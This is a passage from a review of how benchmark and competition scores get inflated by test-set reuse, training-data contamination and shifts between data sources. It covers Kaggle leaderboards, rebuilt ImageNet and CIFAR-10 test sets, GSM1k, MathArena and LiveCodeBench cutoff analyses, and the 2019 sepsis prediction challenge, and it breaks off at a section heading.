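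*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, higher public accuracy generally went with higher private accuracy across all submissions. In the exception, the organisers had not divided the data at random.

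Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10%. Two of the four competitions with the most submissions showed a deviation of about 1 point, and the public score was higher in only one of them. Averaged over all the submissions in a competition, the gap between public and private accuracy was usually between −2 and +2 points and centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. One was the competition with the faulty division, and the others had test sets that were tiny or effectively tiny, such as one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

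A stricter test did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a purely random division would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would allow. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among the teams' first submissions, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. But with a test set of almost 200,000 cases, a gap far too small to matter can still be statistically significant. (Many submissions also came from similar software, which breaks the test's assumption that they are independent.)

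Roelofs and colleagues conclude that competitors rarely overfit much in practice, and question whether limiting the reuse of test data helps. Their first conclusion is well supported for large test sets, but their doubt about limits goes beyond the evidence, because the Kaggle competitions they studied already limited submissions. Competitors also knew that the private data would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to tune their models to the public score. Roelofs and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting, about a hundred times as many as the typical medical-imaging task has.

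### Why the worst case is rare

Reusing test data inflates scores less when systems make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

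If a test set suits one model, it will also suit a similar one, so testing an extra similar model is less likely to produce a higher score by chance. Suppose 1,000 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 75.6% (the average of the 66 ImageNet models), take a test of 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by about 4.4 points. If they agree as often as the ImageNet models do, it will exceed it by about 2.8. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within 1 point of the truth with 95% probability. Under the ordinary bound, they could test about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity raises that about fourfold. Both numbers are for models fixed in advance. Similarity also helps when models adapt to earlier scores, but it is harder to calculate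 by how much.

Another reason is how researchers use scores. Blum and Hardt observe that a researcher who only checks whether a new system clearly beats the record is in effect following the Ladder. Such a researcher ignores most of the information that the voting method uses.

Arora and Zhang estimated a ceiling on the gap between a system's test error and its true error, based on how briefly its design can be described. They imagine an expert who knew everything about the field up to the day the test set appeared and then fell asleep. If a short message is enough for this expert to rebuild the system, the design can't contain much information about the test data. They estimated that the message for ResNet-152, a leading image classifier of 2015, takes 426 bits, or 729 if the expert doesn't know an influential earlier model. The classifier's error on the test images was 4.49%, counting an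 answer as right if the correct category was among its first five guesses. With 95% confidence, its true error was at most 7.39%, or 8.49% with the longer message. These limits leave room for a gap of about three or four percentage points, but rule out the much larger gaps that the worst-case theory allows.

### Small gains and hidden attempts

Newer evidence also shows that large gaps are unusual, but it gives reason to be suspicious of small improvements. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, examined Kaggle's record up to June 2025 and found that public and private scores typically differed by 5–10% of the range of public scores. This figure isn't directly comparable with the better-looking 2019 result, because it counts differences in either direction and so includes chance. It also includes changes in the data, because some competitions took their private test data from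 a later period.

In one of these competitions, teams forecast Walmart's daily sales. Many multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which fitted the public period and the rise in June sales in earlier years. Sales didn't rise that way in June 2016, and some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, while others that hadn't adjusted their forecasts climbed thousands of places. The teams had tuned to the public data, but the trend had also changed, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

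*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) analyses its author's own entry in a challenge on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. The entry finished 69th of 690 teams. Kooklan compared how 65 individual changes affected the error score on the challenge's 103 public and 206 private test images. Of the 29 changes that shifted the public score by at least 0.01, 23 shifted the private score in the same direction. Of the 20 small corrections made late in the competition, only 9 shifted both scores in the same direction, about what chance would give.

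The corrections that went into the final entry lowered its public error from 0.24843 to 0.23922 but raised its error on the private images by 0.00025. Kooklan had picked them from about 20 candidates, mostly because of public gains of 0.002 to 0.004. Kooklan estimated that a gain on 103 images had to reach about 0.011 to 0.017 to stand out from chance. The tuning did almost no harm to the system, but it inflated the public score. This is one person's entry, so other teams' corrections may have held up better.

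Readers of a published score usually can't see how many attempts came before it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 language model on a public comparison platform before one release and published the best. If 27 equally good variants had independent scores, the best score would exceed their true performance by about two standard errors on average. Variants of one model resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but outsiders don't know by how much.

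Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand for each degree of similarity between the variants. They show that this similarity is easy to mismeasure. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, on which the models agreed much less, produced 91% of the chance variation in the average. The correlation between the averaged scores was 0.46. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants adds about 0.6 standard errors to the score at a correlation of 0.90, and about 1.5 at 0.46.

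They then examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Only three were statistically significant even before any allowance for hidden attempts, and one of those would no longer be supported if the developer had tried three or more variants. So hidden selection matters only for the few leads that pass an ordinary significance test. The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. If the developer used benchmark scores to design new variants, the inflation could be larger.

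### When the model has seen the questions

A score on 1,000 cases can take only 1,001 values, so each submission reveals at most about 10 bits. The answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions holds up to 1,000 bits. A system with the key in its training data can therefore exploit far more information than one whose developers see only scores. Researchers call it contamination when test cases, or close copies of them, enter a system's training data. Contamination is part of the adaptivity gap because the system depends on the particular cases in the test.

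Suppose a language model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions in a benchmark. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%.

Contamination also happens with images. Kooklan found that 26 of the 35 expert-measured ultrasound images in a public benchmark showed the same tissue as images in the training data of both the challenge and a widely available measuring tool. That left only nine images for a fair comparison, too few to rank methods.

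Language models are especially exposed to test data because developers train them on vast amounts of text from the internet, where most benchmarks are published. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they tested knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. This shows that the models had seen the data, but not how many points that adds to a score. OpenAI gave exposure to the solutions as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Other researchers have estimated the inflation by writing new mathematics questions in the style of an old benchmark.

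The Kaggle result is weak evidence on this problem, because competitors there saw scores but not the private answers, and the private data had usually never been public. If a whole benchmark is online, a model may have memorised both halves equally well, so comparing them would show no gap. Agreement between models does not rule out memorisation either, since models that have memorised the same answers will also agree. Sculley and colleagues add that people expect a language model to handle tasks unlike any in its training data, while a random split produces test cases that resemble the training cases.

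One proposal is to treat a benchmark as compromised as soon as anyone publishes it or sends its questions to a model over the internet, and to replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of competitions on unseen data. The proposal comes mostly from employees of Kaggle, which runs such competitions, but the designs it describes do address contamination. In CAFA 5, a competition on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions for proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published results. The AI Mathematical Olympiad used problems that mathematicians wrote for the competition. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems reported during that time.

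These designs have drawbacks. The data are no longer unseen after the test, so nobody can repeat it under the same conditions, and Sculley and colleagues therefore regard each result as a snapshot. The safest arrangement, in which the organisers run the models offline on their own computers, excludes any model that its developer won't hand over. Data from a later period may also differ from earlier data, as the Walmart sales did, so a drop in performance doesn't necessarily indicate contamination.

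Even on unseen data, the winning score can be partly luck. If 1,000 teams each guessed the answers to 1,000 new yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin, the best team would still score about 55%. To measure how well the winning system performs, the organisers would have to test it again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

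## Do results hold on a fresh test set built the same way?

Organisers could settle this question by drawing twice as many test cases as they need and withholding half for a few years. Any later drop on the withheld half would be due to chance or to tuning on the released half, because both halves come from the same population. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two benchmarks that had guided image classification research for most of a decade. So for their 2019 paper they rebuilt both test sets from new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

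### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its creators paid students to pick suitable images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. To build a new test set the same way, Recht and colleagues first traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun, because the mix of nouns within a category matters. The most common noun among the airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One team member then took the students' role and picked about 9,000 unused images for the same nouns, and another took the original researchers' role and removed the unclear ones. From the rest, they drew about 2,000 images with the nouns in their original proportions, leaving out near-copies of images already in CIFAR-10.

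For ImageNet, the team built a new version of the usual 50,000-image test set. They downloaded 208,145 candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mostly from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object, and at least ten workers judged every picture. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clear it is. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies among the originals in each category. They then drew ten new pictures per category with the same spread. They checked all 10,000 by hand and ran no system on them until the set was final.

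Every system then lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark and system | Old test | New test | Drop | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet, the best system | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
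| ImageNet: PNASNet, the best system | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The drop on ImageNet was large by the standards of the field. On the more lenient measure that accepts the right category among five guesses, the best system fell from 96% to 90%, roughly what the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored on the old images. But the ranking hardly moved, and straight lines fitted the old and new accuracies well:

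$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one.

### Harder images or overfitting?

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point. Researchers had compared systems on the old images for years, but if the drops came from tuning to those images, later systems should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more on the new images in both benchmarks, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to the distribution gap. They think the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how people had judged them.

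Several other checks on CIFAR-10 supported the same conclusion. The team moved the old test images into the training data, held out some of the training images for testing, and retrained three systems. One of them scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, against 93.6% on the old test and 84.9% on the new one. Adjusting another system's settings to suit the new images raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and training it on half of the new images added no more than half a point.

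The team also found that about 8% of the old test images had near-copies in the training data. If a system with a score of 93% got all of those right, its accuracy on the rest would be 92.4%, so the copies explain less than a point of the drop on the new test set. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the most systems had got wrong and were 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones than on the old ones, so people did not find the new images harder.

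In the most telling experiment, the team drew three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only how strongly workers had to agree that a picture matched its label. They measured agreement by selection frequency, the share of workers who selected the picture. On the main version, with an average selection frequency of 0.73, systems scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. On a version with an average of 0.85, they scored 3.2 points lower. On a third, which kept only the ten most often selected pictures in each category and averaged 0.93, they scored 2.1 points higher. All three versions had correct labels, yet scores differed between them by about 14 points, as much as separated nearly all the neural networks tested.

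Harder images can also account for the slope. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and each system has a skill *s*. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve and a system gets an image of difficulty *τ* right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), its accuracy on the whole test is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

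Raising the average difficulty lowers the fraction in brackets by the same amount for every system, but Φ flattens out towards 100%, so more accurate systems lose fewer points. If the fraction falls by 0.5, a system with 95% accuracy drops to 87% and one with 85% drops to 70%. The lead between them grows from 10 points to 17, which gives a slope of about 1.7, as on CIFAR-10.

This weakens the slope as evidence against overfitting. If harder images alone push the slope above 1, they can hide moderate tuning that lowers it. Recht and colleagues also concede that their experiment can't detect tuning that inflates every system's score by the same amount.

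### How noise in a matching variable creates a gap

The main version of the new ImageNet test had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original (0.73 against 0.71), so its pictures were at least as clear by the workers' judgement, yet systems scored much lower on them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to the way the two tests were matched on selection frequency. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, which is the share of all possible workers who would select it.

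Noise that favours neither side can still produce a bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select it, or ambiguous, meaning 50% would. In the original test set, 80% of the pictures are clear because its makers filtered for quality. The new pool has not been filtered yet, and only 30% of its pictures are clear. Ten workers judge every picture, and the team replaces each original picture with one from the pool that got the same number of votes.

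Take the pictures with eight votes. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time and an ambiguous one 4.4% of the time, so the share of clear pictures among those with eight votes is

$$\text{original: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.044} = 95\% \qquad \text{pool: } \frac{0.3 \times 0.194}{0.3 \times 0.194 + 0.7 \times 0.044} = 65\%$$

The pool contains so many ambiguous pictures that a fair number of them reach eight votes by luck. Repeating the calculation for every number of votes shows that 69% of the pictures in the rebuilt set are clear, compared with 80% in the original. A system that gets 90% of clear pictures and 40% of ambiguous ones right would score 80% on the original set and about 75% on the rebuilt one. The score drops even though nobody has tuned anything and the votes in the two sets match perfectly.

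The team can't detect the problem from the votes it used for matching, because both sets average 8.2 out of 10 on those votes. Ten new workers would give the rebuilt set an average of about 7.8. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones.

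Using more workers per picture reduces the bias. Engstrom and colleagues show this in a smooth version of the example, where selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for shares between 0 and 1. With *n* workers per picture, the rebuilt set is a blend of a perfectly matched set, with weight *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*), and unfiltered pictures from the pool, where *α* and *β* describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. If both are 2, unfiltered pictures make up 29% of the blend with ten workers and 9% with 40.

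Engstrom and colleagues then measured the effect on the real data. They showed all the new ImageNet pictures and a subset of the old ones to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had previously scored slightly higher. Both figures were higher than before, probably because they admitted only workers with a good record. But the bias also showed up in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five of the original votes per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

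To correct for it, they reweighted the new pictures so that their selection frequencies had the same spread as those of the old pictures. Using votes from 40 workers, this cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes are somewhat noisy, so they estimated the remaining bias in two ways. The jackknife, which recalculates the result with one worker left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5.

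The slope of the line also fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. A slope of 1 still gives no sign that later systems had overfitted more than earlier ones. However, tuning would also produce a constant gap of 3.6 points if it inflated every score equally, a possibility the original experiment couldn't exclude.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest other reasons for the remaining gap. Some workers select more pictures than others whatever the pictures show, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Workers' standards may also have shifted between the two studies. Workers had accepted the old pictures both when ImageNet was built and again years later, while only the later workers had to accept the new ones.

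The systems did get more of the new images wrong, but the correction shows that the rebuilt set was not equivalent to the original. Most of the drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence of how the systems would do on new images of the original kind.

The same bias affects any test set rebuilt by matching on a noisy measurement, such as a single radiologist's rating of image quality. It pulls the new set towards the pool it comes from, so a set from an unfiltered pool will usually be too hard. Matching on a patient's age is safe because a record gives it exactly. For noisy measurements, the easiest precaution is to choose the cases with some of the readings and check them with the rest. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with the original votes, the readings used for selection overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

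### New questions in the style of an old test

Rebuilding a test is especially useful for language models, because their training data may contain the old questions. In 2024 Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to resemble the school mathematics test GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed 170 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since language models struggle with bigger numbers.

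Matching on the size of an answer creates no bias of the ImageNet kind, because the size is known exactly. The number of steps was only a rough estimate of difficulty, and the team checked the result on people. Nineteen annotators tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. Two models trained before GSM8K appeared did about equally well on both tests, but this is a weak check because such early models solve so few problems.

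The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop, and some Claude models scored slightly higher on the new problems.

For a model that gets about 80% right, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on two tests of this size is about 3 points, so a drop of 8 points is not chance, but a drop of 2 could be. Harder questions can't fully explain the drops, because models with similar scores on GSM8K fell by different amounts. The leading models' results are less reassuring than they look, because a model that can solve 95% of such problems without having seen them gains at most 5 points by memorising the answers, which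 the test could hardly have detected.

Memorisation was probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more points on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One mathematics model lost many points even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The team suspects that the model's training rewarded reasoning steps that suited GSM8K. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems; Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of them.

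### Tests that renew themselves

Some benchmarks take their questions from a source that keeps producing new ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics competitions. Its organisers run language models on the problems within hours or days of each contest, before developers could plausibly have trained on them. By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

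They also ran the models on the previous year's problems. The earlier contest may have been easier, so they used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. If the best 5% of contestants scored at least 60% one year and 50% the next, a model should show the same fall. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME, the American school competition, than their 2025 results would predict. One, QwQ-Preview, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the less famous Harvard-MIT tournament, which fits the idea that training data contain fewer copies of its problems.

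AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 10-point gap for a single model could be due to chance in which problems were set. Comparing with human scores corrects for contests that are harder for everybody, but not for those that happen to suit models. The 40-point gap is too large for either effect to explain. New contest problems may not be unseen either, since Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME already existed online in a similar form.

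The published error bars are also too narrow for claims about new problems. GPT-5 led the table with 91.3% on 130 problems, with a margin of 2.4 points. That margin was calculated as if the four attempts at each problem were independent, so for new problems it could be as wide as 4.9 points. The wider margin would still separate the strongest models from the weakest, but not the top three, which scored within a point of each other.

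School competitions have since become too easy to separate the leading models. In MathArena's September 2026 results, reproduced in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME. GPT-5.5's documented training data end in December 2025, before that contest, so it could not have memorised the problems. On questions drawn from research papers in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70%. MathArena now also tests whether models can prove recent research results and recognise plausible but false statements (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). A renewed test can therefore stay unseen and difficult, but its scores from different years no longer describe the same research problem.

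### Before and after the training cutoff

LiveCodeBench does something similar for programming. It collects problems from three competitive programming sites and records when each one appeared, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language models that uses the benchmark. One release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. An evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

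Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model's scores on earlier and later problems can't measure how much it memorised. Suppose a model solves 70% of the earlier problems and 60% of the later ones. It may have memorised some of the earlier solutions, or the later problems may be harder or use ideas that became common after its training ended. Given these scores, the share of earlier problems it would have solved without memorisation could be anything from 0% to 70%, and testing it on more problems of the same kind would not narrow that range.

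A model can do worse on newer questions without having memorised the answers to older ones. One study gave five leading models forecasting questions, such as whether an event will happen by a given date, whose outcomes became known only after the models' training cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to crowd forecasts, on the earlier half of the questions, because their knowledge of the world was fresher for those.

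To isolate memorisation, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden change in scores at a model's training cutoff. Real ability should fade gradually as problems become more recent, while the benefit of memorisation should end at the cutoff. They also subtract the results of comparison models with other cutoffs, which removes changes in difficulty that affect all models alike. On LiveCodeBench, they found a drop of 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its cutoff of October 2023, and of 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its cutoff of April 2024. Neither model showed a significant drop at any of the five other dates they tried. A drop at each model's own cutoff is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a simple before-and-after gap, although the method measures score inflation only for problems close to the cutoff.

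Both of those models are from 2024. On the forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop at the cutoffs of four newer models, including GPT-5.5, when they compared them with models from other companies. They did find one when they compared GPT-5.5 more closely with archived forecasts by other OpenAI models. They caution that the tests showing no significant drop could have missed small effects. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive programming problems, also reports no sudden fall by year of release for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a comparison by whole years and without control models could easily miss one.

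In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and models no longer did worse on problems published after their training cutoff. With scientific papers, models did worse after the cutoff when they had to fill in words missing from the abstracts, but 2.2 points better on 1,643 questions that a language model had written from the papers. This is probably because models recognise text they have seen, and rewriting makes it harder to recognise. If so, similar scores before and after the cutoff on rewritten questions don't show that the source material was absent from the training data.

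Altering a problem can make it harder. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate was 82.4% on programming problems from 2020 and 63.8% on those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, its success rate was 38.2 points lower for 2020 (44.2%) and 23.1 points lower for 2024 (40.7%). *AlgoBench* treats this gap as a sign of how much of the score could be memorisation. But if the model's training data end in October 2023, as they do for the version that Zhang and Stadie tested, it can't have memorised problems from 2024, so the 23-point gap must come mostly from the altered versions being harder. The other 15 points of the 2020 gap may be memorisation, since the success rate on altered versions barely changed between the two years.

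### What can a single drop be blamed on?

Suppose a system scored 86% on an old test of 1,000 scans and 80% on a rebuilt test of the same size. The 6-point drop combines chance in both samples, tuning to the old test (the adaptivity gap) and differences between the two source populations (the distribution gap). The margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The two scores are not enough to tell how much of the rest comes from tuning and how much from harder scans.

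A second system can help if its developers never used the old test. If it also drops by 6 points, the new scans are probably harder. If it doesn't drop, tuning is the better explanation. The second system should be about as accurate as the first, because harder cases lower the accuracy of weak systems more than that of strong ones. When Zhang and Stadie tested language models for memorisation, their estimates were not significant with a well-matched control model, but one rose noticeably when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

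With many systems, researchers can also check whether the drop grows with the amount of tuning, as Recht and colleagues did, or whether it differs between systems with equal scores on the old test set, as it did on GSM1k. None of these comparisons can detect inflation that affects every system equally. To detect that, researchers need the locked half of the original data, which Recht and colleagues recommend that future organisers set aside.

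A score that holds up on one new test set is just as hard to interpret, because easier cases can cancel out the effect of tuning. If Recht and colleagues had built only the version with the pictures selected most often, they would have reported that ImageNet scores rise by 2 points on new data.

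## Do results hold on data from other sources, and do rankings hold better than scores?

A rebuilt test set imitates the original as closely as possible. Using a system in a new hospital is a harder test, because nobody has tried to match the hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping to the training data. In external validation, medical researchers score a finished system at an institution that contributed nothing to its development. Most such studies cover one system or a few, but a 2019 challenge evaluated systems from dozens of teams this way.

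### The 2019 sepsis challenge

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe a challenge they organised to find programs that could warn doctors early. The programs read the records of intensive care patients, with up to 40 measurements and personal details for each hour, and decided every hour whether to raise an alarm. The ideal alarm came six to twelve hours before sepsis began.

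The records came from three American hospital groups. The organisers published the data of 40,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (hospital A) and Emory University Hospital (hospital B). They kept the data of 24,819 other patients hidden. These patients came from A, B and a third, unnamed group (hospital C), and no team saw any data from C. In the official phase, each team could submit up to ten entries and saw their scores only on the hidden patients from hospital A. At the end, each team nominated one entry, and the organisers ran it once on all the hidden data. The 104 teams submitted 853 entries, of which 430, from 88 teams, ran well enough to get a score.

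The organisers designed their own metric, clinical utility, which added or subtracted points for each hourly decision. For a patient who developed sepsis, an alarm earned the most points six hours before onset, and the penalty for not raising one grew over time after that. Programs received a small penalty for alarms more than twelve hours before onset and for alarms on patients who never developed sepsis. The organisers then rescaled the total so that a perfect program would score 1 and a program that never raised an alarm would score 0.

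These are the clinical utility scores of the five highest-placed teams:

| Place | Team | All hidden patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can I get your signature? | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2 | Sepsyd | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3 | Separatrix | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4 | FlyingBubble | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5 | CTL-Team | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

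Another team, SailOcean, scored slightly higher overall (0.364), but PhysioNet, which ran the challenge, left it out of the final ranking because it had not met all the conditions.

At hospital C, a program that never raised an alarm would have beaten all five. Judging by the figures in the table, hospital C carried only about 13% of the weight in the overall score, so a program could win with 0.36 despite a poor result at one of the three hospitals.

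Teams got feedback on hospital A's hidden patients but none on hospital B's, yet the five averaged 0.417 at A and 0.407 at B. Tuning to the hidden data therefore can't explain the fall to −0.112 at C, nearly all of which comes from a distribution gap.

The order changed as well. Sepsyd and CTL-Team had the lowest scores of the five at hospital A and the highest at hospital C. Reyna and colleagues measured this across all the systems with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The rank correlation of the utility scores was 0.95 between hospitals A and B. It was −0.03 between A and C and 0.01 between B and C, so a system's rank at either of the known hospitals did not predict its rank at the new one.

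### Why the choice of metric changes the verdict

The organisers also scored every system with a more common metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Many systems first calculate a risk score *r* for each case and then raise an alarm if it exceeds some threshold. AUROC ignores the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without it:

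$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\,(r_{\text{ill}} > r_{\text{well}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. By this metric, the ranking carried over to hospital C almost intact.

| Rank correlation between | By clinical utility | By AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A and B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hospitals A and C | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Hospitals B and C | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The two metrics ranked the systems similarly at the hospitals the teams knew, with a rank correlation of 0.79 at A and 0.84 at B, but at C the correlation was 0.05. Freiesleben and Zezulka list two conditions for carrying a result from one benchmark to others: performance must be robust across related problems and data, and scores under one metric must be informative about scores under other relevant metrics. Checking the second condition only at A and B would have suggested that it held.

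An invented example shows how metrics can give different results for the same system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patient-hours need an alarm, and the system's risk scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in those hours and on 0 in the rest. Its AUROC is 0.76. With a threshold of 1.5, it raises an alarm in 31% of the 20 hours that need one (about 6) and in 7% of the other 980 (about 65). If a right alarm earns 1 point and a false one loses 0.05, the system gets 2.9 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.14.

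At a new hospital, some difference in the records increases every risk score by 1. The AUROC is still 0.76, because the order of the cases has not changed. But the system now raises alarms in about 14 of the 20 hours that need one and in about 302 that don't. It loses 1.3 points overall and scores −0.06, which is worse than if it never raised an alarm. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would restore the old score of 0.14.

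If the risk scores of different systems shift by different amounts at the new hospital, the utility ranking there will depend heavily on which systems' thresholds still fit, while the AUROC ranking will stay the same. This would produce the pattern at hospital C, but the published results don't prove it was the cause.

Reyna and colleagues suggest that systems did badly when they had learned one hospital's habits of collecting data, presumably such as how often staff order a particular blood test. The results of the top five systems give this idea mixed support. The title of CTL-Team's paper mentions "informative missingness", which suggests that its system used gaps in the records as a signal, and those gaps ought to differ between hospitals. Yet its score fell less at hospital C than the scores of three others in the top five.

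The reference labels may also have meant something different at hospital C. The organisers dated the onset of sepsis partly from when staff ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. If doctors at one hospital order them sooner, the same patient gets an earlier onset time there. That can change the score, because the metric depends on how many hours before or after onset a prediction is made.

AUROC is the better guide to how a program will perform at a hospital that can reset the threshold using its own patients. If the hospital installs the program as delivered, the utility score is the better guide, and the ranking from hospitals A and B is of no use to it.

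### How much do intensive-care systems usually lose?

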